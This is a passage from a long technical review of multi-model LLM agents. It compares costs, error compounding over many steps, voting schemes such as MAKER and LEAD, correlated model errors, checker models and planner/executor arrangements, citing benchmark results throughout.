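| None | 35 of 43 | $0 |

Hosting only two kinds of call did as well as hosting all five and cost 28% as much across all 46 requests. This is the closest published test of the position paper's proposal, and it supports replacing some calls more than replacing all of them. The test was small and took place in one building, and the only judge knew which arrangement was running.

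The costs leave out the electricity and hardware for the local models, which ran on an NVIDIA computer with 128 gigabytes of memory that the researchers received through an NVIDIA grant. The middle arrangement saved about 3.8 cents per request. If a suitable computer cost $3,000, a household would have to make about 78,000 requests to recover that, which would take more than four years at 50 a day. An office building with thousands of requests a day would recover the money much sooner.

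Some requests did not need even a small model. Wactorz matched several of them to ready-made programs and ran those instead of having a model write code.

Delegent replaces some of the strong model's calls in a coding agent with calls to a small model. It is based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, whose main model can hand subtasks to helpers. The strong model stays in charge and changes the code, while a small model investigates the code and runs tests. The strong model receives a short instruction to delegate certain tasks, take as few steps as possible and bear in mind that the helpers' reports can be wrong. The small models have no special training.

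Gu and Lin ran several arrangements on 50 long programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. The last column shows the total cost divided by the number of solved tasks.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol in every role | 29 | $2.11 | $3.64 |
| The same, with the new instruction | 34 | $1.27 | $1.86 |
| With the instruction and Qwen3.8-27B as helper | 29 | $0.81 | $1.39 |

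The instruction alone cut GPT-6.1-Sol's cost by 40%. Gu and Lin attribute about three-fifths of the total reduction to the instruction and two-fifths to the small model, Qwen, but that split depends on the order of the changes. Adding Qwen first saved 45 percentage points and the instruction another 22, which would attribute two-thirds of the reduction to Qwen. A developer should therefore try better instructions before comparing an agent made of several models with a single large one.

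The instruction also explains how replacing GPT-6.1-Sol's own helpers, which accounted for 53% of its cost, could reduce the total by 62%. The saving was larger because the main model also did less work.

MiniCPM5-2B, a model small enough for a laptop, was almost as good a helper. Together, it and GPT-6.1-Sol solved 30 tasks, with about the same spending on GPT-6.1-Sol. When Gu and Lin tried MiniCPM5-2B alone on 30 tasks, it solved none. It also depended on the instruction, and the pair solved only 22 tasks without it.

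The savings were smaller when the strong model worked more efficiently. Working alone, Claude Opus 5.5 needed 18 turns per task and GPT-6.1-Sol needed 84, and delegation reduced Opus's cost only to 69% of what it was alone. Delegation also took longer. The median DeepSWE task went from 25 minutes to 38 with Qwen, and short programming tasks took about twice as long. A small model responds quickly only if it runs on fast enough hardware.

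In a separate test on 694 search questions, spending on GPT-6.1-Sol fell to 41% of its original level with no change in the number of correct answers. This figure leaves out the cost of the small model, Qwen, which made an average of 194 calls per question. Spending on GPT-6.1-Sol fell by 5.4 cents per question, so each Qwen call would have to cost less than 0.028 cents for the total to fall. In Gu and Lin's coding tests, the average Qwen call cost 0.09 to 0.12 cents at Chutes's prices. Search calls may be cheaper because Qwen answered them without a reasoning stage, but someone who has to rent Qwen might save nothing.

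### Cost per token and cost per completed task

A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low bill. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a comparison by Chen and colleagues in which, of two models, the one with the lower list price actually cost more in about one of every three cases. The lower-priced model often generated much more text while reasoning, and in agents it could also take more turns.

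Agents can read many more tokens when they fail than when they succeed. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) tested agents on one software task and found that the median failed run read 181,806 tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median successful run.

Retrying failed tasks has limited benefit because the tasks left over are mostly hard ones. In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) estimated the effect for one coding agent by reusing its recorded runs. Allowing four attempts instead of one raised the share of completed tasks from 59.7% to 70.0%, but it also raised the cost per completed task from about $0.70 to $1.32. Each additional completed task cost about $5.

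Cost per completed task also leaves out the damage from failures. If an attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and causes a loss of *L* when it fails, its expected total cost is

*c* + (1 − *p*) × *L*

Yang and colleagues report that Gemini costs $1.74 on average and succeeds 89.7% of the time, while Gemma4 26B in an adapted harness costs $0.07 and succeeds 80.2% of the time. Gemma is the better choice if a failure costs less than about $17.50. In the general harness, where Gemma succeeds only 31.4% of the time, that threshold drops to about $2.90. If an employee has to spend half an hour correcting a wrong budget, Gemma may cost more than Gemini even in the adapted harness.

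Other studies found much lower thresholds at which a larger model is worth its price. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), switching an agent from a small model to a large one cost about 3 cents more per task and raised the success rate by 17.5 to 26.7 percentage points, so each additional success cost roughly 10 to 19 cents. The test had only 40 tasks, and only the largest difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that on difficult mathematics questions, the more expensive reasoning models became the better choice once a mistake cost more than $0.20. Those models are now old, but few business errors cost less than $0.20.

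Which model is the best value also depends on how reliable the agent has to be. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 business tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per successful attempt, at 12.7 cents, and GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth. When the ranking counted only tasks that a model completed in all 20 runs, Astra rose to second and GPT-5.6 Sol fell to third.

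### What happens as large models get cheaper?

Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling vary widely. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price per token for a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with no clear fall in 2026. Zhu could not establish whether the price per completed task had fallen, and his data on this covered too few models to test the faster estimates.

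The estimates differ partly because they track different things. Many of the faster ones follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. For a recurring step such as extracting orders, the developer needs the cheapest model that passes the test, so the faster estimates may be closer to the relevant price. This reasoning does not apply to the agent's planner if the developer always wants the best model available. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that the prices of flagship and economy models had followed very different paths, and that input prices ranged from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens.

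If the prices of large and small models fall at the same rate, small models still save the same percentage but less money. Suppose an agent costs $100,000 a year to run on a large model. Small specialised models save 54% of this but cost $30,000 a year to maintain, so the company gains $24,000. If model prices then fall by 40% and the agent does the same amount of work, the gain shrinks to $2,400. After another 40% fall, the company loses more than $10,000 a year by using the small models. Heavier use of the agent could restore the gain.

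Much of the fall in prices comes from new small or cheap models. Zhu's index moved most in the months when models such as o3-mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 nano appeared. This supports Belcak and colleagues' claim that smaller models can do a growing share of the work. But it weakens the case for developers training and hosting their own models, since they can rent a cheap general model from a shared service. Kasnesis and colleagues found that using Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Sonnet 5 for every call in their benchmark cut the bill by 75%, with no local hardware to buy, though accuracy fell from 95.4% to 89.6%. Using Haiku only for planning and writing code, and local models for the rest, cut the bill by 95%, with accuracy at 92.5%.

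## How do errors add up over many steps?

In the Wactorz benchmark, the mix of Claude Haiku 4.5 and local models was 92.5% accurate, compared with 95.4% for Claude Sonnet 5. The difference is small on a single call, but if a task needed 20 calls and every one had to be right, the chance of completing it would be 21% with the mix and 39% with Sonnet 5.

### From step accuracy to task length

Step accuracy, *p*, is the probability that an agent does one step of a task correctly. The agent gets two steps right with probability *p* × *p*, and *n* steps right with probability

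*p*ⁿ

Setting this equal to a target *s* and taking logarithms gives the number of steps the agent can complete with probability *s*:

*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Step accuracy | Steps completed with 50% probability | Steps completed with 90% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |

When the per-step accuracy *p* is close to 1, the task length with a 50% chance of success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this to argue, in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, that benchmarks of short tasks can hide progress. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on such a benchmark, but it makes the length about ten times as long.

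Small differences in accuracy also add up over many steps, which can put small models at a disadvantage. The wholesaler's test could not reliably distinguish 96% accuracy from 97%, but over a chain of similar steps, a specialist with 96% accuracy would have about a 50% chance of failure after 17 steps, while a large model with 97% would reach that point after 23.

In an agent made of several models, the accuracy *p* differs from step to step, and the chance of success is the product of these accuracies. If nine steps are 99.5% accurate and one is 80% accurate, the agent completes about 76% of its tasks. Making the nine good steps perfect would raise this only to 80%, while improving the weak one to 90% would raise it to 86%.

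### When is the formula wrong?

The formula holds only if errors are independent, accuracy stays constant and the agent never recovers from a mistake. Real agents violate all three conditions, which can make them more or less reliable than the formula predicts.

If errors cluster in the same tasks, more tasks succeed than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, 5% of requests confuse an agent so much that it fails at every step, and it makes no errors on the rest. Its accuracy at each step is then 95%, and it also completes 95% of tasks, however long they are.

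Some agents also notice and fix their mistakes. *ReflectPO* (2026) measured how often Qwen3-8B does this on τ²-Bench, the customer-service test, and on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Terra, looked for explicit errors in each run and checked whether the agent later recovered. It found errors in 96% of the τ²-Bench runs and 79% of the Berkeley runs. The agent recovered from only 18.74% of its erroneous steps, and it corrected every error in 14.19% of the runs that had any.

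At that recovery rate, an agent with 99% step accuracy would have an effective error rate of about 0.81% per step and reach 85 steps instead of 69. Assuming no recovery is therefore slightly too pessimistic for a small model like this one.

### A long task with nothing to plan

To test whether accuracy stays constant, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct totals are 88 and then 57.

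The researchers ran 100 sequences on each of seven open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and made them answer without reasoning. All except the two 4-billion-parameter models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models still went more turns before making a mistake, but even the largest, Qwen3-32B, made one within 15 turns in more than half of its sequences. By the formula, that means an average step accuracy of about 95% or less.

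The first turn is easier than the others because the total starts at zero, so the model only has to copy a number from the dictionary. Later turns also require addition, but when Sinha and colleagues tested lookup and addition separately, with no total to maintain, the models were nearly perfect at both over many turns. Accuracy declined slowly when the models received the numbers directly and kept a running total, and faster when they also had to look up the numbers. The difficulty seems to come from keeping track of a changing value while doing something else.

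*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a follow-up on Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, supports the same conclusion. Inserting blocks of extra text into long tasks harmed the models' ability to update a counter at every step far more than it harmed their work within a step. An agent's code can keep a counter, a list of completed orders or a budget without error, so a developer has little reason to leave these records to a model.

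### Self-conditioning

In these runs, accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation got longer. This could be because models handle long texts less well, or because they imitate their own earlier mistakes, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

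Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Larger models lost less accuracy, and very large ones such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect. As the share of wrong answers in the history increased, every model without reasoning became less accurate, including the very large ones. This is probably because training teaches a model to continue a text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a text full of mistakes contains more mistakes.

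Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B dropped below 50% so soon. Sinha and colleagues count a sequence as failed from its first mistake, and until then the history contains no mistakes to imitate. The effect matters after the first mistake, when an agent might otherwise recover. The researchers also manually reviewed a small number of failed runs by more realistic agents. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test for general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. They caution that whether a step in such a task is right is often a matter of opinion.

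Reasoning before each answer largely removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained to reason were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the share of errors in their history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This could be because their training rewards solving the task, or because the software deletes their earlier reasoning, so they think about each turn afresh. Prompting Gemma3 models to think step by step did not have the same benefit.

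Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro added 120, Claude Sonnet 4 added 432 and GPT-5 added 2,176, all with at least 80% accuracy. These models date from 2025, and their newer successors can probably add more. Reasoning narrowed the gap between larger and smaller models, but the larger model still stayed accurate for longer when both could reason.

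Asking a model to check its previous total before continuing was less useful. It helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks filled the context window and accuracy then fell faster. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes during the check.

A simpler remedy was to delete the old turns. Gemma3 12B stayed accurate considerably longer when it was given only the most recent part of the conversation. That works here because the latest total contains everything the model needs, but an agent handling a customer's complaint may need something the customer wrote twenty messages ago.

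### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that keeps the history as short as possible. It makes a separate model call for every step, and each call starts from an empty conversation.

The task was Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks this takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the position of the disks, and had to return the next move and the new position. Under the strategy, if the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the player moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't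 involve it.

The model was GPT-4.1 mini, which made roughly one error in 1,000 steps when its answers were of normal length. At that rate it would fail long before the millionth step. MAKER therefore samples several answers for each step and accepts the first one to lead every other by *k* votes.

#### The voting formula

Suppose each vote is right with probability *p* and otherwise goes to a single wrong answer, which is the worst case. For every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The right answer's sequence contains *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as its mirror image. These are the odds that the vote ends correctly, and they correspond to a probability of

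1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.95, the odds that a single vote is correct are 19 to 1, and the odds that an answer leading by three votes is correct are 19³ to 1, or 6,859 to 1. If voting rarely picks the wrong answer, reaching a lead of *k* votes takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) calls on average. The table applies these formulas to a task of 100 steps.

| Accuracy of one call | Lead required | Success over 100 steps | Calls per step |
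|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | no voting | 0.6% | 1 |
| 95% | 3 | 98.6% | 3.3 |
| 80% | 6 | 97.6% | 10 |
| 60% | 21 | 98.0% | 105 |

Voting can make a mediocre model very reliable for about three times the price, but the price rises quickly for poorer models. If the model is right less than half the time (*p* < 50%) and always makes the same error, the wrong answer usually wins, and adding votes makes it win more often. If the errors are spread over many different answers, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes.

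The required vote lead grows slowly with the length of the task. At 95% accuracy per call, a lead of 3 gives at least a 95% chance of completing 100 steps, and a lead of 6 is enough for a million. The expected number of calls for *s* steps therefore grows in proportion to *s* × ln(*s*), only slightly faster than the number of steps. The votes for one step can run at the same time, so voting need not add much delay.

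#### The run and its cost

Meyerson and colleagues first tested several models on a random sample of steps to estimate what a full run would cost. GPT-4.1 mini had by far the lowest expected cost, even though GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest price per token among OpenAI's models and o3-mini, a reasoning model, had the lowest error rate. The researchers write that choosing GPT-4.1 mini saved thousands of dollars. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper still, but its hosting service was less reliable.

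With a required lead of 3, the run needed more than 3.1 million calls and solved the puzzle without a wrong move. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.1 mini, so the result doesn't show that a model small enough for a laptop could do it. MAKER used the same model for every call, so it was not an agent made of several models.

Before counting a vote, MAKER discards any answer that is malformed or longer than 750 tokens. About 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong. These long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they often occurred on the same steps, so two votes on a step could both be wrong. Repairing malformed answers instead of discarding them led to more steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

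A badly formatted answer can be a sign that the model is confused. AutoGPT's early code hid this sign when it patched broken JSON to recover a command. Constrained decoding has a similar drawback, since its grammar makes every answer valid. If a step takes little compute, it may be better to allow invalid answers and ask the model again when one appears.

Each call in MAKER handles one step because calls that handle more rarely agree. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, giving each call 100 steps at 95% accuracy per step would make the task about 160 times as expensive, since hardly any call would get all 100 right. At 99.9% accuracy the increase is only about 10%, and longer calls would avoid resending the instructions for each step. Cutting a task into the smallest possible pieces therefore helps mainly when the model is unreliable at each piece, or when a long history makes it unreliable.

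### Why did voting help MAKER so much more?

Sinha and colleagues also tried voting. They sampled many quick answers from Gemma3 12B on each turn and took the most common one, using about as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning would have. Voting improved accuracy only slightly, not enough to make up for the lack of reasoning or to match a larger model.

One difference is that all of Gemma's samples on a turn were generated from the same growing conversation, so anything in it that caused an error in one sample was likely to cause errors in the others. A MAKER call contains only the current position and the previous move, and a wrong answer that loses the vote never appears in a later prompt.

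Another difference is that Gemma had to answer at once, while GPT-4.1 mini wrote out its analysis before each move, using 256 tokens even in one of its shortest answers. Meyerson and colleagues call GPT-4.1 mini a "non-reasoning" model because it wasn't specially trained to reason, but it still reasoned in the ordinary sense. Without writing anything out, none of the Qwen3 or Gemma3 models could keep a correct total when they received two words per turn, and voting can't help a model that is usually wrong.

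So the two results are compatible. Voting corrects occasional errors by a model that can do the step, but it can't supply an ability the model lacks. A small model needs to be right well over half the time on each step before a developer can improve reliability by making more calls.

MAKER's conditions are also unusual. The researchers supplied the strategy, so no model had to work out how to divide the task. In a preliminary experiment without a fixed plan, GPT-4.1 mini split multiplication problems into parts by itself and voted on each split. With enough votes, it solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model compute an MD5 checksum through a chain of dependent tool calls, with a transcript of 196 steps. It made the arithmetic reliable by sampling each basic operation several times. Ordinary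 code can do all of these tasks instantly, so they are useful as tests, but the results are weak evidence about work for which nobody can write the program.

Votes are easy to count in Towers of Hanoi because two right answers are identical. They are also easy to count for the wholesaler's order specialist, since code can compare the four fields exactly. But two good draft replies to a complaint will hardly ever match. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, though the model would make its own errors.

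### Steps that a model consistently gets wrong

More votes help only if the errors are random. Suppose one step in 1,000 is of a kind the model consistently gets wrong. Even if voting removes every other error, the chance of completing 1,000 steps is at most 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 5,000 steps it is below 1%.

MAKER came close to this problem at step 10,241, which needed 18 votes. Some calls read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and tried to move disk 13. In the printed examples, two calls that made this mistake gave different new positions, which split their votes and probably helped the right answer win. The error-free run suggests that voting with GPT-4.1 mini would fail on fewer than about one in 350,000 steps of this puzzle, but the steps of other tasks can be much less uniform.

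In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested models on one such task, Checkers Jumping. In this puzzle, *n* red checkers and *n* blue checkers on a single line must swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. The models were given the strategy and made one move per call. The voting version required a lead of 3 votes. Each success figure comes from 50 runs.

| Model | *n* | Moves | One call per step | With voting | With LEAD |
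|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle of size 14, none of size 15 and nearly all of size 16. Errors that built up evenly with the number of moves could not produce this pattern. Most steps had almost no errors, but at size 15 GPT-5.2 was wrong more than half the time on a few steps, and the whole run fails if voting selects a wrong answer at any step.

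LEAD, the researchers' own method, gives the model a little more context on difficult steps. It first collects several one-step answers and accepts them if they all agree. If they don't, the model predicts eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and the one before it, and LEAD chooses the current step by a vote among these predictions. A model that gets a step wrong in isolation may get it right as part of a longer sequence. For o4-mini at size 13, the average attempt used 7 million tokens with LEAD, compared with 1.5 million with voting and 0.5 million with single calls.

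Pushkin and Abbé did not discard suspicious answers as MAKER does, so their comparison is not a full test of it. In their examples of the hardest steps, both models miscounted a long row of identical checkers and wrote a board that was too short or too long. MAKER's code rejects any position in which a disk is missing or appears twice. A similar rule for checkers would reject these boards, and the right answer might then win the vote. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that discarding answers would help when a model is confidently wrong, and that seems right for errors that leave a valid board. It still makes sense for a developer to check what the repeated errors have in common before adopting a more complicated method.

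### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If models tend to fail at different steps, a second model could get past the steps where the first one fails. Checkers Jumping at size 13 gives some support for this, because the steps that caused trouble differed much more between models than between repeated samples from one model. Pushkin and Abbé suggest combining models for this reason, though they didn't test it.

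Larger studies are less encouraging. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer.

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
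|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when their companies and architectures differed. Replacing both models with more accurate ones therefore leaves fewer errors, but a larger proportion of them may be common to both models.

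The figures for chance assume that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen. But some questions have one very plausible wrong option, and a few may have a mistake in the answer key, so part of the agreement may have nothing to do with how the models were built. Whatever the cause, on questions like Helm's, an agent that accepts any answer both models give would accept a wrong answer in about 60% of the cases where both are wrong.

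*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The gap between models and people is harder to explain this way, although the human figures come from other research, which may have used easier or harder questions.

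These findings are consistent with the result from Checkers Jumping. Models learn facts and common misconceptions from much of the same text, so it makes sense that they share errors of knowledge and judgement. Errors in copying a long row of symbols probably depend more on the details of a particular model. If so, a second model will be more useful for checking whether the order specialist copied an address correctly than for checking whether a customer has a valid complaint. None of these studies tested that distinction directly.

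### Using one model to check another

Suppose an executor (the model that carries out a step) is wrong 1% of the time, and a checker catches 90% of its errors, which the agent then corrects. The error rate falls to 0.1%, and the number of steps the agent has a 50% chance of completing without an error rises from 69 to 693. If the checker instead misses half of the errors because it shares the executor's blind spots, and catches 90% of the rest, the error rate falls only to 0.55% and the number of steps rises only to 126.

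In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured how much a checker helps across 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine sets of problems. One model keeps producing solutions until another accepts one. The gain is the percentage of accepted solutions that are correct minus the percentage of all solutions that are correct. If 60% of all solutions and 75% of accepted solutions are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points.

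Models gained least from checking their own work, more from checking by another model of the same family, and most from checking by a model of a different family. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. The most capable models gained almost nothing from checking their own work, perhaps because they already check it while solving a problem. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

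Lu and colleagues also found that checking helps less as the two models' answers become more alike. The large model that taught the wholesaler's specialist is therefore a poor choice of checker, and a model from another developer would probably do better.

The checker also has to be accurate enough. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the key contained some of the same errors they made. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the key was mistaken. A small model that checks a strong planner in this way would reject some good plans. It can do better if it checks something narrower than the whole task, such as whether a plan includes every item the customer asked for.

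*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested newer models on a more practical job, reviewing code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the 30 pieces, which contained 150 planted errors. The reviewers were Claude and three models from other companies. Two reviews by Claude, each in a new session, together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another model together found 56.7%.

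That gain may not have come from variety alone. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest of the three outside models, was no better at reviewing than Claude itself. The study also has a single author, Song, who acknowledges that its records of the Claude reviews are weak. It is better evidence for adding a capable second reviewer than for adding a cheap one, and even the best pair missed more than two-fifths of the errors.

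Checks by ordinary code, such as the wholesaler's catalogue lookup, do not share the model's blind spots. There may be no such check for an ambiguous date like 3/4, so the most reliable step is to ask the customer.

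## Does dividing the work beat one strong model?

Tests that compare a divided agent with a single model often change both how the work is divided and which models do it. ToolOrchestra differed from GPT-5 working alone in both ways, so its lead could have come from either. The Wactorz tests kept the same five types of call and changed only the models that handled them, so they did not measure the effect of dividing the work. To measure that effect, researchers have to give every role the same model.

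### One model as both planner and executor

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a divided version on 729 office tasks in ServiceNow (IT support), GitLab (software development) and ERPNext (business records such as orders and invoices). The single agent worked in a terminal, where it wrote commands that read and changed the platform's records directly. In the divided version, a planner explored the platform and wrote a plan, and an executor with the same model and tools carried it out.

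| Model | Arrangement | ServiceNow | GitLab | ERPNext | All tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | single agent | 73.6% | 76.5% | 67.6% | 72.7% | $0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | planner and executor | 71.5% | 80.8% | 74.4% | 74.8% | $0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | single agent | 79.1% | 80.2% | 76.8% | 78.7% | $1.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | planner and executor | 79.7% | 76.1% | 79.7% | 78.8% | $1.41 |

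With Sonnet, dividing the work raised the success rate by 2 points and the cost by 43%, so each additional completed task cost about $11. The gain could be due to chance, because each overall success rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points. With Opus, the stronger model, the two arrangements were practically equal.

The results differ more by platform. With a planner, Sonnet completed 24 ERPNext tasks that it had failed without one, and 13 of those were "hard" tasks, which create several linked records. The planner spent much of its time looking up how the records worked before any changes were made. For example, it might find that a field's label contradicts its meaning. But the net gain was only about 14 tasks, so the divided version must also have failed about 10 that the single agent completed. On GitLab, where most tasks are straightforward, adding a planner lowered Opus's success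 rate by 4 points.

Bechard and colleagues got better results than with the planner and executor, at lower cost, by letting a single Sonnet agent save notes on what had worked and read them during later tasks. This agent completed about 76% of tasks across the three platforms, at about $0.38 per task. The test favoured notes because ServiceNow's tasks came in sets of ten variations, but much office work is repetitive too. Switching to Gemini 3.1 Pro helped even more. Working alone without notes, it completed 77.5% of the tasks at $0.09 per task.

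### Does the executor follow the plan?

A plan can also fail to help because the executor does not follow it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Each model filled every role in its own runs, so here too only the division of work varied. In one arrangement, the model wrote a plan that was included in the prompt for an ordinary ReAct loop, but no code enforced it.

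The agent often departed from the plan. A program checked whether it had carried out the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. Oota and colleagues report that only 22% to 45% of runs passed on three of the four benchmarks, although their detailed results include one model at 12%. Agents were less likely to follow longer plans. In ALFWorld, the simulated household, they kept to plans of four or five steps in 37% to 50% of runs, but to plans of six or seven steps in only 5% to 21%. These figures are rough, because two people who judged 100 of the runs agreed on only 71.

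The researchers then wrote code that enforced four kinds of plan:

- *Predefined* code runs a fixed list of steps.
- *Sequential* code runs one step at a time and lets the model revise the rest.
- *Hierarchical* code has an orchestrator split the task into subgoals, which workers carry out.
- *Search* code asks for up to four competing plans, runs each from a fresh start, and has a model judge which run went best.

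These are DeepSeek's success rates on ALFWorld, SWE-bench Verified (real software faults to fix) and WebArena (a set of simulated websites).

| Arrangement | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% | 38.4% | 45.5% |
| Plan in the prompt only | 48.0% | 36.0% | 47.2% |
| Predefined | 55.6% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Sequential | 63.3% | 39.5% | 38.9% |
| Hierarchical | 84.0% | 44.2% | 53.7% |
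| Search | 91.8% | 40.0% | 58.0% |
| Model picks one of the four | 72.1% | 41.5% | 46.0% |

The paper's main result is the rise on ALFWorld from 48% to 92%, but enforcement is only part of the cause, because Search also made more than three attempts per task on average. To measure the effect of extra attempts, the researchers ran the agent without a plan three times and let the same judge choose a run. This reached only 52.6%, and at least one of the three runs succeeded on only 60.0% of tasks, so extra attempts can't explain most of the gain. The hierarchical result is a cleaner comparison because it reached 84.0% without several complete attempts, though it used more model calls than a plain loop.

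The reported rise from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified looks less impressive given that the agent with no plan scored 38.4%. When the judge chose among three runs without a plan, the score was 41.0%. Predefined and sequential plans made little difference on SWE-bench Verified, and on WebArena they did worse than no plan. Only particular plan structures seem to help, and only on particular tasks, while enforcing an unsuitable plan can reduce performance.

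When models chose the structure themselves, they did no better than the same mix of choices assigned to tasks at random. The apparent quality of a plan was not a good guide to success either. On ALFWorld, a judge gave DeepSeek's plans an average of 2.84 out of 3 when the plan was only in the prompt and 2.53 when the model used Search, even though Search succeeded nearly twice as often. A developer should probably try a few structures on real tasks and hard-code the best one.

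A much smaller experiment suggests that enforced checks can matter more than planning. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) tested a model with 8 billion parameters on questions that needed four linked lookups, keeping the model fixed and varying the components around it. The two versions without checks answered none of the ten questions, and every run continued until it reached a limit on steps or tokens. A version with checks but no planner answered eight and declined to answer the other two. Adding a planner to that version made it worse.

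The pilot had only 47 runs on five questions. The versions with checks also had other controls on the loop, such as a limit on how much of each search result entered the history. Those controls alone might have kept a small model from getting lost, so the pilot can't show how much the checks contributed.

### Different models in the two roles

Unlike these experiments, *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) gave the roles different models. It kept the division of work fixed and tried all nine pairings of GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen2.5-VL 72B and Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner and executor. The planner wrote one plan from the request and the first screen, and never revised it.

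The test used 158 WebArena tasks that an agent without a separate planning stage had failed in all 25 attempts, five with each of five models. Each pairing tried every task five times with each of four plan formats: a numbered list, a checklist, pseudocode and a short narrative. The researchers multiply two measures to get the success rate:

success rate = share of tasks solved at least once × share of runs that succeed on those tasks

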